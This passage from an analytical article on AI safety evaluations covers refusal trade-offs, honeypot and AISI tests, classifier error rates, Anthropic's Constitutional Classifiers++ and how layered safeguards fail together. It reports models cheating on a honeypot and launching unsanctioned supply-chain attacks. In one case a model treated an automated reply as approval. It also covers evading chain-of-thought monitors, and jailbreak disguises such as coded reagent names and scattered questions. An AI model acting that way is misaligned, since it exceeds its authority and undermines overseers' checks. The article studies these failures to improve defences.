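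Astra scored 0.998 on the same severe requests. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.057 to 0.002, a factor of nearly 30. But Astra wrongly refused about twice as many harmless biology requests as Sol did, scoring 0.978 for not refusing them, compared with Sol's 0.989.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common the two kinds of request are. Suppose users send a million harmless biology requests and a thousand severe ones, all similar to OpenAI's test prompts. Astra would refuse about 11,000 more harmless requests than Sol and give about 55 fewer unsafe answers. That could easily be worth it when the requests are for help with a dangerous pathogen, but it might not be for milder harms. OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for these biology scores, so it's hard to know how much of the small difference on harmless requests is due to chance.

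Better resistance to jailbreaks also didn't make Astra safer than Sol on every set of ordinary requests. On cybersecurity requests from real chats, Astra's average safety score was 0.970, below Sol's 0.983. In the most realistic of the agent tests, Astra scored 0.997 and Sol scored 0.985.

OpenAI can also switch on a stricter refusal boundary for Astra. With it on, Astra scored 0.977 for safe answers over a wider range of dual-use biology prompts. This is a different test of the same weights, so neither score can substitute for the other.

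### What zero failures can show

Refusal tests involve a user who wants something harmful. To find out whether a model misbehaves without such a user, OpenAI set up a honeypot, a vulnerable target that a well-behaved agent should leave alone. It used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, where an agent has to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret string called a flag. It put a second flag in the systems surrounding the test. Reaching this flag was about as hard as solving an easier ExploitGym problem, so an agent stuck on its assigned task could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems instead.

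With no production safeguards and at the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version of the test. Sol tried to exploit the honeypot in 59.6% of those runs, and Astra again made no attempt.

A measured failure rate of zero still has a confidence interval. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%.

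More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't broaden the test, which involves only two planted services in unusually difficult hacking challenges. OpenAI's own caveat about zero failures concerns this limited breadth.

OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought in this test often considered how it was being tested, mostly whether the task was deliberately impossible. An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. However, OpenAI says it did not build honeypot training environments to target this evaluation. It had penalised cheating on other tasks, and Astra's result is some evidence that the penalties discouraged cheating here too.

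### A prompt is a layer too

A test with all the classifiers off can still include a safeguard if the system prompt contains one. OpenAI measured this effect by running its workplace test with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default. The test puts agents into realistic applications for things like email, sales and project management. It gives them ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, although every task can be completed safely. These are the rates of misaligned outcomes that OpenAI reports:

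| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy, a few paragraphs of instructions in the prompt, cut Sol's overall rate by more than half without any change to the weights. It did much less for Astra, which already did better without the policy than Sol did with it. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt will have the same effect on a new model as it had on an old one.

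Adding the policy to the prompt also reduces the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's from 5.5 to 2.7. The higher ratio better reflects what changed in the model, while the lower one better reflects what changed for users.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's results because the gap between the models is enormous on the honeypot but only "2-3x" in realistic work environments. It argues that OpenAI trained away particular kinds of misbehaviour and left the underlying misalignment in place, and finds the pattern hard to explain any other way. But the "2-3x" figure matches the runs with the confirmation policy, where a safeguard had already prevented many of Sol's failures. The post also says that mild misalignment flags were almost equally common for the two models in a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, whereas OpenAI reports them in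 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol.

The honeypot gap is still much larger than a factor of 5.5, so the criticism remains. But another explanation is plausible. Attacking a honeypot takes sustained effort, while an agent can fail a workplace task by misreading an ambiguous instruction. Training against cheating might prevent honeypot attacks but do much less to prevent such misreadings.

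Another LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects more generally to drawing conclusions about alignment from misbehavior rates on mundane tasks. The objection is fair when these numbers are used to call Astra "aligned", but it is weaker against the narrower claim that Astra misbehaved less often than Sol in these tests.

### AISI's test of Astra without its cyber classifiers

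OpenAI's caveat about zero failures was justified. Before Astra's release, AISI tested in a different way whether it would exceed its authority, and this time it did worse than Sol. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, which AISI ran with the cyber classifiers off to see what the model would attempt without intervention. The agents had to complete difficult cybersecurity challenges, and AISI counted attacks on open-source software outside the challenges. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk.

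Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The completion rate depends on skill as well as willingness, because a weaker agent might try and fail. But skill can't explain the whole difference, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

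The instructions made a big difference. OpenAI's card, published more than three weeks before AISI's report, includes earlier figures from the same work. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI made the restriction more explicit, the count fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 1.4%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the time, so the 12% shouldn't be treated as another estimate of the later 29.2%.

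Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It then received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and Help Net Security reports that it sometimes treated this as approval. Astra sometimes went ahead even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, which makes it harder for even a lenient grader to call this a misunderstanding. It is also hard to see how such a reply could authorise an attack on someone else's software.

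AISI sees simulation awareness as the main limitation. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the test provides much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. However, in earlier incidents, other companies' models described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their permitted limits. A model that makes this mistake could do real damage while believing it was in a test.

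AISI designed the scenarios to resemble situations in which models had already misbehaved, and it switched off classifiers that OpenAI had built to block attacks on third parties. The 29.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra makes such attacks in ChatGPT or Codex. The result also doesn't show that the classifiers would have worked, because AISI didn't test them here. If they missed a tenth of the attacks, about 2.9% of runs in the same scenarios would still end in an attack.

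The result refutes any claim that Astra always stays within its authorised scope when no filter is present. It also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI and AISI each gave Astra a hard hacking task and a tempting target outside it, but one recorded no attacks and the other recorded attacks in more than a quarter of runs.

### Helpful-only models

Refusals protect users, but they make it harder for a developer to measure how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed. When a model refuses a virology question, the developer can't tell from the refusal whether it could have answered correctly.

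OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.33% on a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, below the expert baseline of 80%. OpenAI also counts refusals and partial answers as correct to get an upper bound on what the model knows, which raises the score to 90%. SecureBio excludes refused questions from the scores in its own tests. Doing the same on OpenAI's test would give about 86%, because Astra answered 38 questions correctly and 44 remain after removing the 16 refusals. Whether Astra scores above or below the expert baseline depends on how the tester treats refusals.

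A helpful-only version of the model avoids much of this guesswork because it has no refusal training and tries to answer everything. OpenAI used one for tests related to its Critical biology threshold, which cover areas where it has trained its public models to refuse. The two versions can differ in other ways too. In a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, so removing refusals may not always reveal more ability.

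If a helpful-only model explains how to do something dangerous, that doesn't disprove any claim about the released model's refusals, because the developer removed refusals from the helpful-only version. The answer shows only what the released model's refusals and filters have to block. A poor score on a test of dangerous capabilities can support a different kind of safety argument, since a model that can't give useful help with a weapon is less dangerous even if someone jailbreaks it.

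Testers can also measure the capability of a model that still has its refusal training by turning off the classifiers and setting a task the model will accept. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a test called Zero Energy, in which agents try to break into a simulated company network that has no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and Sol never succeeded.

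The agent was told to break into the network here, so success is evidence of skill, not misalignment. In AISI's supply-chain test the same classifiers were off, but an attack meant the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Readers can't tell from the phrase "tested without safeguards" whether a test was meant to measure skill or misalignment.

AISI says the Zero Energy results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public deployment. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, says the results also don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

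### Whether anyone meets the unfiltered model

A natural objection is that these tests matter little to customers, because customers never use the unfiltered model. A car maker doesn't judge a car's safety by testing it without brakes. If the classifiers catch nearly everything, a weak model behind them might be acceptable, and publishing its failure rate could alarm people about harms they are unlikely to encounter.

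The objection is right about ordinary users, because measuring how likely ChatGPT is to give them dangerous instructions requires testing it with every safeguard running. But a model sometimes runs with only some of its filters, or none.

OpenAI deliberately gives some customers fewer restrictions. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue, a form of its trusted access for security work, raises the share of proof-of-concept exploit tasks that Astra completes from 2.4% to 92%. But with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of less restricted cyber requests, so the access is far from unfiltered.

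Developers also reuse models in new products. On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents powered by Astra that can work for long periods across email, Slack and other services. Their longer working time raised questions that the original tests hadn't covered. When OpenAI increased the number of tasks between a dot's first and last from five to ten, the share of samples with moderate violations of scope rose from 8.6% to 19.7%, though none was severe. The model's tendencies carry over to such a product, but filters designed for short chats may not suit it.

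People switch off classifiers for good reasons during testing and internal use. Sol's two actions on the live internet happened in that setting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour by the model itself, and monitoring an additional layer. A company that relies mainly on alignment has to know how the model behaves without monitoring.

Finally, someone could steal the weights. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them, which suggests that it takes this possibility seriously. After a theft, even the refusal rates measured with the filters off would be too optimistic, because the thief could retrain the model to stop refusing, as can anyone who downloads published weights. The 91.5% from the cyber jailbreak test would then offer little reassurance, and the helpful-only model's scores would better indicate what the thief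 had gained.

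## Testing the classifiers on their own

Tests run with the filters off measure how much harmful content a model writes. To find out how much of that content the classifiers catch, the developer runs them separately over stored conversations and counts their mistakes. Some classifiers also have their own safety documents, such as the model card listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page for a stand-alone classifier that detects child sexual abuse images.

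### From a written policy to two error rates

The developer first needs a written policy on what the classifier should block, because without one nobody can tell whether a block is a mistake. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its policy a constitution. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents.

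The next step is to label examples as harmful or harmless under the policy and keep them out of the classifier's training data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested some of Anthropic's classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges (each a prompt and the model's reply) from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training.

Then the developer sets a threshold. Comparing two classifiers' miss rates is fair only if both block about the same amount of harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, before comparing how many attacks got through.

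Developers usually estimate the two error rates from different data. Real traffic is good for estimating the false-positive rate because almost all of it is harmless, but for the same reason it is little use for estimating the miss rate. If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 5% of those, a reviewer would have to read, on average, about 2 million of the exchanges it lets through to find one miss. Developers instead build a test set with many harmful examples, so the miss rate they report depends on which examples they chose.

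### Fifty false alarms for each harmful exchange

Suppose the same classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.05% and screens 10 million exchanges, about 100 of which are harmful. It catches 95 of the harmful exchanges but also blocks about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct.

The share of correct blocks depends on the base rate, which is the share of all exchanges that are harmful. If π is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate:

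share of blocks that are correct = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

The table applies the same classifier to 10 million exchanges at four base rates.

| Harmful exchanges | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% |
| 1 in 2 | 4,750,000 | 2,500 | 99.9% |

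The last row shows what a developer would get from a test set in which half the examples are harmful. A classifier that was right in 99.9% of its blocks in testing could therefore be wrong in 98% of its blocks in the product.

At the lowest base rate, lowering the miss rate hardly reduces the number of false alarms per harmful exchange caught. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would still leave 50 false alarms for each, while halving the false-positive rate would halve that number. The classifier may still be worth having, because blocking 1 in 2,000 harmless exchanges does little harm compared with letting through instructions for a weapon. But a single block is weak evidence against a user, and a developer that banned accounts after one block would mostly ban innocent people.

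The average also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. If 1% of harmless exchanges concern laboratory biology and all the false alarms fall on them, biologists have 5% of their exchanges blocked. Something like this can happen in practice. Cunningham and colleagues found that one of their classifiers flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the others did, although all had the same refusal rate on WildChat. False alarms can also affect people working in unrelated fields. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

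### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic published the design of Constitutional Classifiers++ in January 2026. The previous version used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the reply without the prompt. Some attackers exploited this separation by telling the model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless on its own. Others scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and had the model put it back together.

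Anthropic first replaced both the prompt classifier and the separate check on the reply with an exchange classifier. The exchange classifier checks the prompt and then, as the model writes, checks each new batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) together with everything before it. This closed much of the gap but increased the computation needed by 50%, because a larger model now had to check the reply.

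A two-stage cascade reduced the compute needed. A classifier about a third the size of the main one checks all traffic and passes roughly 10% of it to the larger one. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms because each leads only to a second check, not a refusal. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but much of that came from newer models and better engineering. The updated second-stage classifier alone needed a third as much compute as before, so adding the first stage contributed a factor of about 1.8.

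The largest saving came from a linear probe, which uses activations that the guarded model has already computed. At each token t, it calculates

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations at that token, W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model, Gemma 3 27B, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

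Such a probe is hard to train because the labels describe whole exchanges, while the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges may start with the same harmless sentences and only one turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The training method therefore gives most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. The method also averages scores over 16 tokens, which stops one odd token from triggering a block.

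The finished system works like this:

1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude writes.
2. If the score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's raw score (before σ is applied) to 0.45 times the external classifier's, and refuses if the total is too high.

Raw scores of 2 from the probe and −3 from the external classifier combine to −0.25, so a strongly negative score from the external classifier can cancel a false alarm by the probe.

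For a month, Anthropic ran this in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning that the system scored real exchanges without interfering in them. It escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of the exchanges it escalated. These are the figures that Cunningham and colleagues give for all four systems, with the cost of the older design set at 100:

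| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's figure of a 40-fold reduction in compute compares the last row with the second, the system that uses the most compute. Compared with the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to the compute used for Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% for the first version.

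The progress on refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from its original 2025 system. A later version of that design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came from something other than the new architecture. The two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates than the final one, but the systems guarded different models, and small differences may only reflect different traffic.

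Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful, the two rates are almost the same. If 1 in 5,000 is harmful, up to 40% of the refusals could be correct. The 0.05% is best read as an approximate upper limit on the rate of false alarms.

### OpenAI's monitor and its published recall

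OpenAI's misuse monitor is also a cascade, but its first tier detects topics, while Anthropic's detects harm. Topics are easier to detect, but any student's biology question may then be escalated to the second tier, the safety reasoner, which takes more compute. For Astra, OpenAI uses two kinds of topic classifier in the first tier, an older kind and a newer one based on activations, and a flag from either is enough to escalate.

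OpenAI can also tolerate false alarms from the activation classifiers that pause Astra's output, since each one only delays the answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives the figures in the first three columns below. It reports the monitor's recall, which is the share of harmful examples caught, or 100% minus the miss rate. The last column is a calculation of what the overall recall would be if checks on the prompt and on the reply missed examples independently.

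| Subject | Prompt | Reply | Overall | Overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The card doesn't define "overall". If it means that the monitor flagged the prompt, the reply or both, and all three figures come from the same examples, the two checks fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the reply raises the figure by less than one percentage point over checking the reply alone.

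These figures are for the GPT-5.6 generation and shouldn't be used as Astra's. In both cards, OpenAI says its reasoning monitor performed comparably to GPT-5.5's in offline tests. The LessWrong post *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards* gives a still older figure, 84%, for the monitor on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's 2025 release of a model that could act on websites.

The test sets differ, so these numbers aren't evidence of a trend. OpenAI built the GPT-5.6 set from borderline or plausibly high-risk cases in real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it hadn't observed in real use. Subject experts checked them. A set with so many borderline cases should produce lower recall than a set of blatant ones. *GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports this effect in a classifier for seriously misaligned actions. It caught 20 of 21 clear examples, but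 only 69% when OpenAI widened the set to 63 borderline ones. With only 21 examples, the first result is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 76% to almost 100%.

The GPT-5.6 table gives the classifiers' recall but not their false-positive rate, so it doesn't show how often they flag harmless content. That rate matters because OpenAI says it made GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and accepts that this creates friction for harmless users. OpenAI lets these users retry blocked prompts on less capable models.

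### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI describes its safety reasoner as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models whose weights it published in October 2025. The operator gives gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy along with the text to check, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before producing a label. Changing the policy therefore doesn't require retraining the model, as it would with an ordinary classifier. A forum that wants to ban a new kind of scam can add a paragraph to its policy and start enforcing it the same day.

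This flexibility means that tests evaluate the policy as well as the weights. Rewriting a rule can change both error rates even if the weights stay the same, so the old scores no longer apply.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one. OpenAI's internal safety reasoner scored 52.2%, and the much larger GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2%. The scores are low partly because OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model labelled the text correctly under all of them. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46.3% (0.926^10 ≈ 0.463). The score also combines misses with false alarms, so it can't be used to derive a miss rate.

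OpenAI also tested the models on a moderation dataset it released in 2022, and both had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful). It doesn't determine the miss rate either. A classifier with 95% precision and about 74% recall has that F1 score and misses about 26% of harmful text. A classifier with the two figures swapped has the same score but misses only 5%.

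OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a reasoning model, particularly on complex risks, and that the reasoning model is slow and expensive. To avoid delays, OpenAI sometimes runs its own safety reasoner after the user has the answer.

A model that follows a written policy might also follow instructions hidden in the text it is checking. In a chat test where a user message tried to override the system prompt, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model passed 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it was built from. OpenAI considers such results less important because it doesn't intend these models for chat. But the text a moderation model checks often comes from people trying to get past it, so the same weakness is worth testing in moderation.

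### Why a high score doesn't limit misses under attack

A miss rate is an average over a test set, but an attacker can choose the inputs. Suppose a classifier catches 950 of 1,000 harmful examples, for a miss rate of 5%, and 40 of the 50 misses use the same sort of riddle. If an attacker discovers that sort of riddle and uses it every time, the classifier may miss close to 100% of the attempts.

The first Constitutional Classifiers had a similar problem. In Anthropic's tests, they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But further testing found the jailbreaks that used coded replies and scattered questions. OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5.6 did not rule out jailbreaks either. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing up to launch, often within hours.

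Disguising a request to get past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. When they disguised the questions and answers with two known attacks, its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A would-be weapon maker who used these disguises might get past the classifier but receive bad advice. The difference between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

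Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit their classifiers to a limited set of cases, and recommend regular human red-teaming as well. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks. If a bug keeps part of a reply from reaching the classifier, the classifier can't flag that part, however well it scored in testing.

The results also depend on what testers count as a catch. In the tests on stored jailbreaks, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point. Even a flag near the end of a long answer would count, although a user could already have read most of the instructions. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their method may understate how often attacks succeed.

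### What the second stage never receives

In a cascade, the second stage can catch only what the first stage passes on. Suppose a topic classifier escalates 90% of harmful conversations and a reasoning model catches 98% of those. The cascade then catches 88.2% of harmful conversations (0.90 × 0.98), and a perfect reasoning model would raise this only to 90%.

A developer that tested the reasoning model only on escalated conversations would report 98% and overlook most of the misses. OpenAI avoids this by reporting results for the two tiers together. The problem is harder to notice in a live product because when the first stage fails to flag a conversation, there is no second-stage result to review. Randomly sampling unflagged traffic would rarely help because harmful exchanges are so scarce. Testers can instead send known harmful examples through the whole cascade and record where each one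 stops.

An attacker would disguise a request differently for each company's first stage. Against a topic classifier, an attacker would try to make a question about a pathogen look like one about cooking. That might not be enough against Anthropic's probe, which checks for harm in any subject. But Anthropic's first stages also depend on known attacks. For the earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, which is little evidence that it would flag an attack no red-teamer had tried.

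### Is an activation classifier independent of the model?

An activation classifier is a separate safeguard in the sense that it can block an answer the model failed to refuse. But it may tend to fail on the same inputs as the model, because it relies only on the model's own activations.

There is reason to expect the probe to be partly independent of an external classifier. A model has to decode a disguised request before it can give a useful answer, so its activations may represent the harmful meaning even when the text looks innocent. Anthropic argues that attackers have a much harder time manipulating these activations than the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Together, the probe and the external classifier stopped more attacks than either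 did alone.

However, that correlation is between two classifiers, so it doesn't show whether the probe fails when the model fails. If a user's false story about vaccine research leads the model to process a dangerous request as routine science, its activations may also resemble those for routine science. The model would then fail to refuse the request and the probe would fail to flag it for the same reason. An external classifier could also misclassify the request because of the story, but its classification wouldn't depend on how the guarded model had processed the request.

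Retraining the model can also change the scores an activation classifier gives to the same stored conversations, while a text classifier's scores stay the same. One update could therefore weaken both the model's refusals and the activation classifier. A claim about an activation classifier has to specify the version of the model it was fitted to.

Monitors that check a model's chain of thought have a similar weakness. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks when testers told it to. This shows that a new model can make an existing kind of monitor less reliable, but it isn't evidence about activations, which may be much harder for a model to control.

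The word "ensemble" understates how much the external classifier in Anthropic's design depends on the probe. The probe decides which exchanges the external classifier receives, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low gets past both. OpenAI's first tier has some protection against this, because the older topic classifier can still escalate a conversation when the activation-based one fails.

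## Testing the whole system and estimating joint failure

A developer that knows how often its model writes harmful answers and how often its classifiers miss them might expect to get the risk to users by multiplying the two rates. The exact rule is:

P(delivered) = P(model produces) × P(classifier misses, given that the model produced)

This holds however much the two layers have in common. The last factor is hard to estimate because it is the miss rate on the harmful answers this particular model writes under these attacks. Classifier tests usually use stored examples from other models and attacks, so the miss rate they measure may be quite different.

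### From 86% to 4.4%

In 2025, Anthropic sent the same 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without its first Constitutional Classifiers. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers, which is the model's own failure rate, and 4.4% of the time with them, which is the joint failure rate. If every attack that beat the guarded model would also have beaten the unguarded one, the classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that the model failed to resist (0.044 / 0.86 ≈ 0.051).

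That 5% may not apply to a new model. Suppose Anthropic had put the same classifiers around a model that resisted all but 2% of the 10,000 prompts. The 5% figure would give an attack success rate of about 0.1% (0.02 × 0.051 ≈ 0.001), but the true rate could be higher. The 200 prompts that still worked on the better model might be the best-disguised ones, and a good disguise can also get a prompt past a classifier. In the worst case, all 200 would be among the 440 that got past the classifiers in the original test, and 2% of attacks would succeed.

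### How much a correlation matters

In the earlier example, testers received harmful content H ten times in 1,000 attempts, when the developer's claimed rates and independence implied at most one. The size of the correlation that would explain this can be calculated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that face the same input:

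P(both fail) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here p and q are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is zero if they are independent and positive if the layers tend to fail on the same inputs. With the claimed rates of p = 0.02 for the model and q = 0.05 for the classifier, the square root is about 0.0305. If ρ is 0.3, the chance that both fail is 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.0305, or about 1%, which is about ten deliveries in 1,000 attempts.

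| Correlation ρ | H delivered per 1,000 attempts | Share of the model's H that the classifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 51% |
| 0.62 | 20 | almost 100% |

The correlation can't go above about 0.62 here, because the two layers can't fail together more often than the model fails. Even a correlation of 0.05, which most people would call negligible, makes deliveries 2.5 times as common as they would be with no correlation.

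The effect grows as the layers improve. If the developer cut both failure rates by a factor of ten, to 0.2% and 0.5%, independence would imply one delivery in 100,000 attempts. With ρ still at 0.3, the true figure would be about one in 1,000. The system would be about ten times safer than before, rather than the 100 times that independence implies.

To calculate ρ, the developer has to know what the classifier would have done on every attempt, including those where the model refused, so there was no harmful answer to check. The developer could get a helpful-only model to answer the refused prompts, then run the classifier on those answers. It is simpler to skip ρ and measure the last factor in the product rule directly, by collecting the harmful answers the model writes and calculating the fraction the classifier misses.

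A good model produces few harmful answers. If it fails in 2% of 1,000 attempts, the developer has about 20 harmful answers on which to test the classifier. If the classifier misses one of them, its true miss rate on this model's output could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, with 95% confidence. Using harmful answers from a weaker model would give a narrower interval, but that interval would describe the classifier's miss rate on the weaker model's output.

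### Has anyone measured it?

OpenAI says it trains Astra's biology refusals and its classifiers separately to decorrelate them, but it gives no figure for how much correlation remains. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers only with each other.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments come closest. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is easy to jailbreak, and ran automated attacks built around 100 harmful requests. The strongest safeguard by far was a guard model, a classifier that checks both the prompt and the reply.

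One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's results allows a rough check for correlated failure. They sent the same 800 attack prompts to Vicuna with and without the guard. Without it, 73.5% of the prompts produced harmful answers. The guard let 14 prompts through, and their figures imply that 11 of those produced harmful answers. If the guard's misses were unrelated to Vicuna's failures, we would expect about ten. The result shows no sign of correlation, but 14 cases are far too few to rule it out. Vicuna's failures are also weak evidence about a model that resists almost every attack, because such a model's rare failures may come from unusually well-disguised prompts.

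The study is more informative about how the layers perform together. Almost nothing got through with the guard in place, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six safeguards without it. They first attacked each safeguard separately and counted the requests that got past all six, which predicted a success rate of 47%. When they attacked the six as one system, 57% of attempts succeeded. The best single safeguard had let through 65%, so stacking lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18 points that the separate tests predicted.

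Part of the gap is probably due to chance, because an automated attack that makes random choices won't succeed on the same requests every time. Such an attack succeeded on about 74% of requests against Vicuna with no safeguards, but the correlation between runs implies that any two runs both succeeded on only about 67%. A developer who mistook those two runs for tests of two different safeguards would credit those safeguards with protection that didn't exist.

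The assembled system also raised more false alarms. When tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. Together they refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. This happened because some safeguards change what the model does and others then react to the change. On another set of harmless prompts, the full system refused 398 of 400. Successful attacks fell from 3% with the guard alone to 2.3% with all seven safeguards, a difference that chance could easily explain, while refusals on the first set of harmless prompts rose from 26% to 83%.

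The study tested research safeguards around a small model, and OpenAI's or Anthropic's layers may combine much better. But it gives good reason to doubt any claim about a whole product that is based on separate tests of its parts.

### Anthropic's bounties and public demo

Testing the whole system usually means red-teaming it, since ordinary traffic contains too few determined attackers. Before its synthetic test in 2025, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its classifiers. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

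Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got through at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

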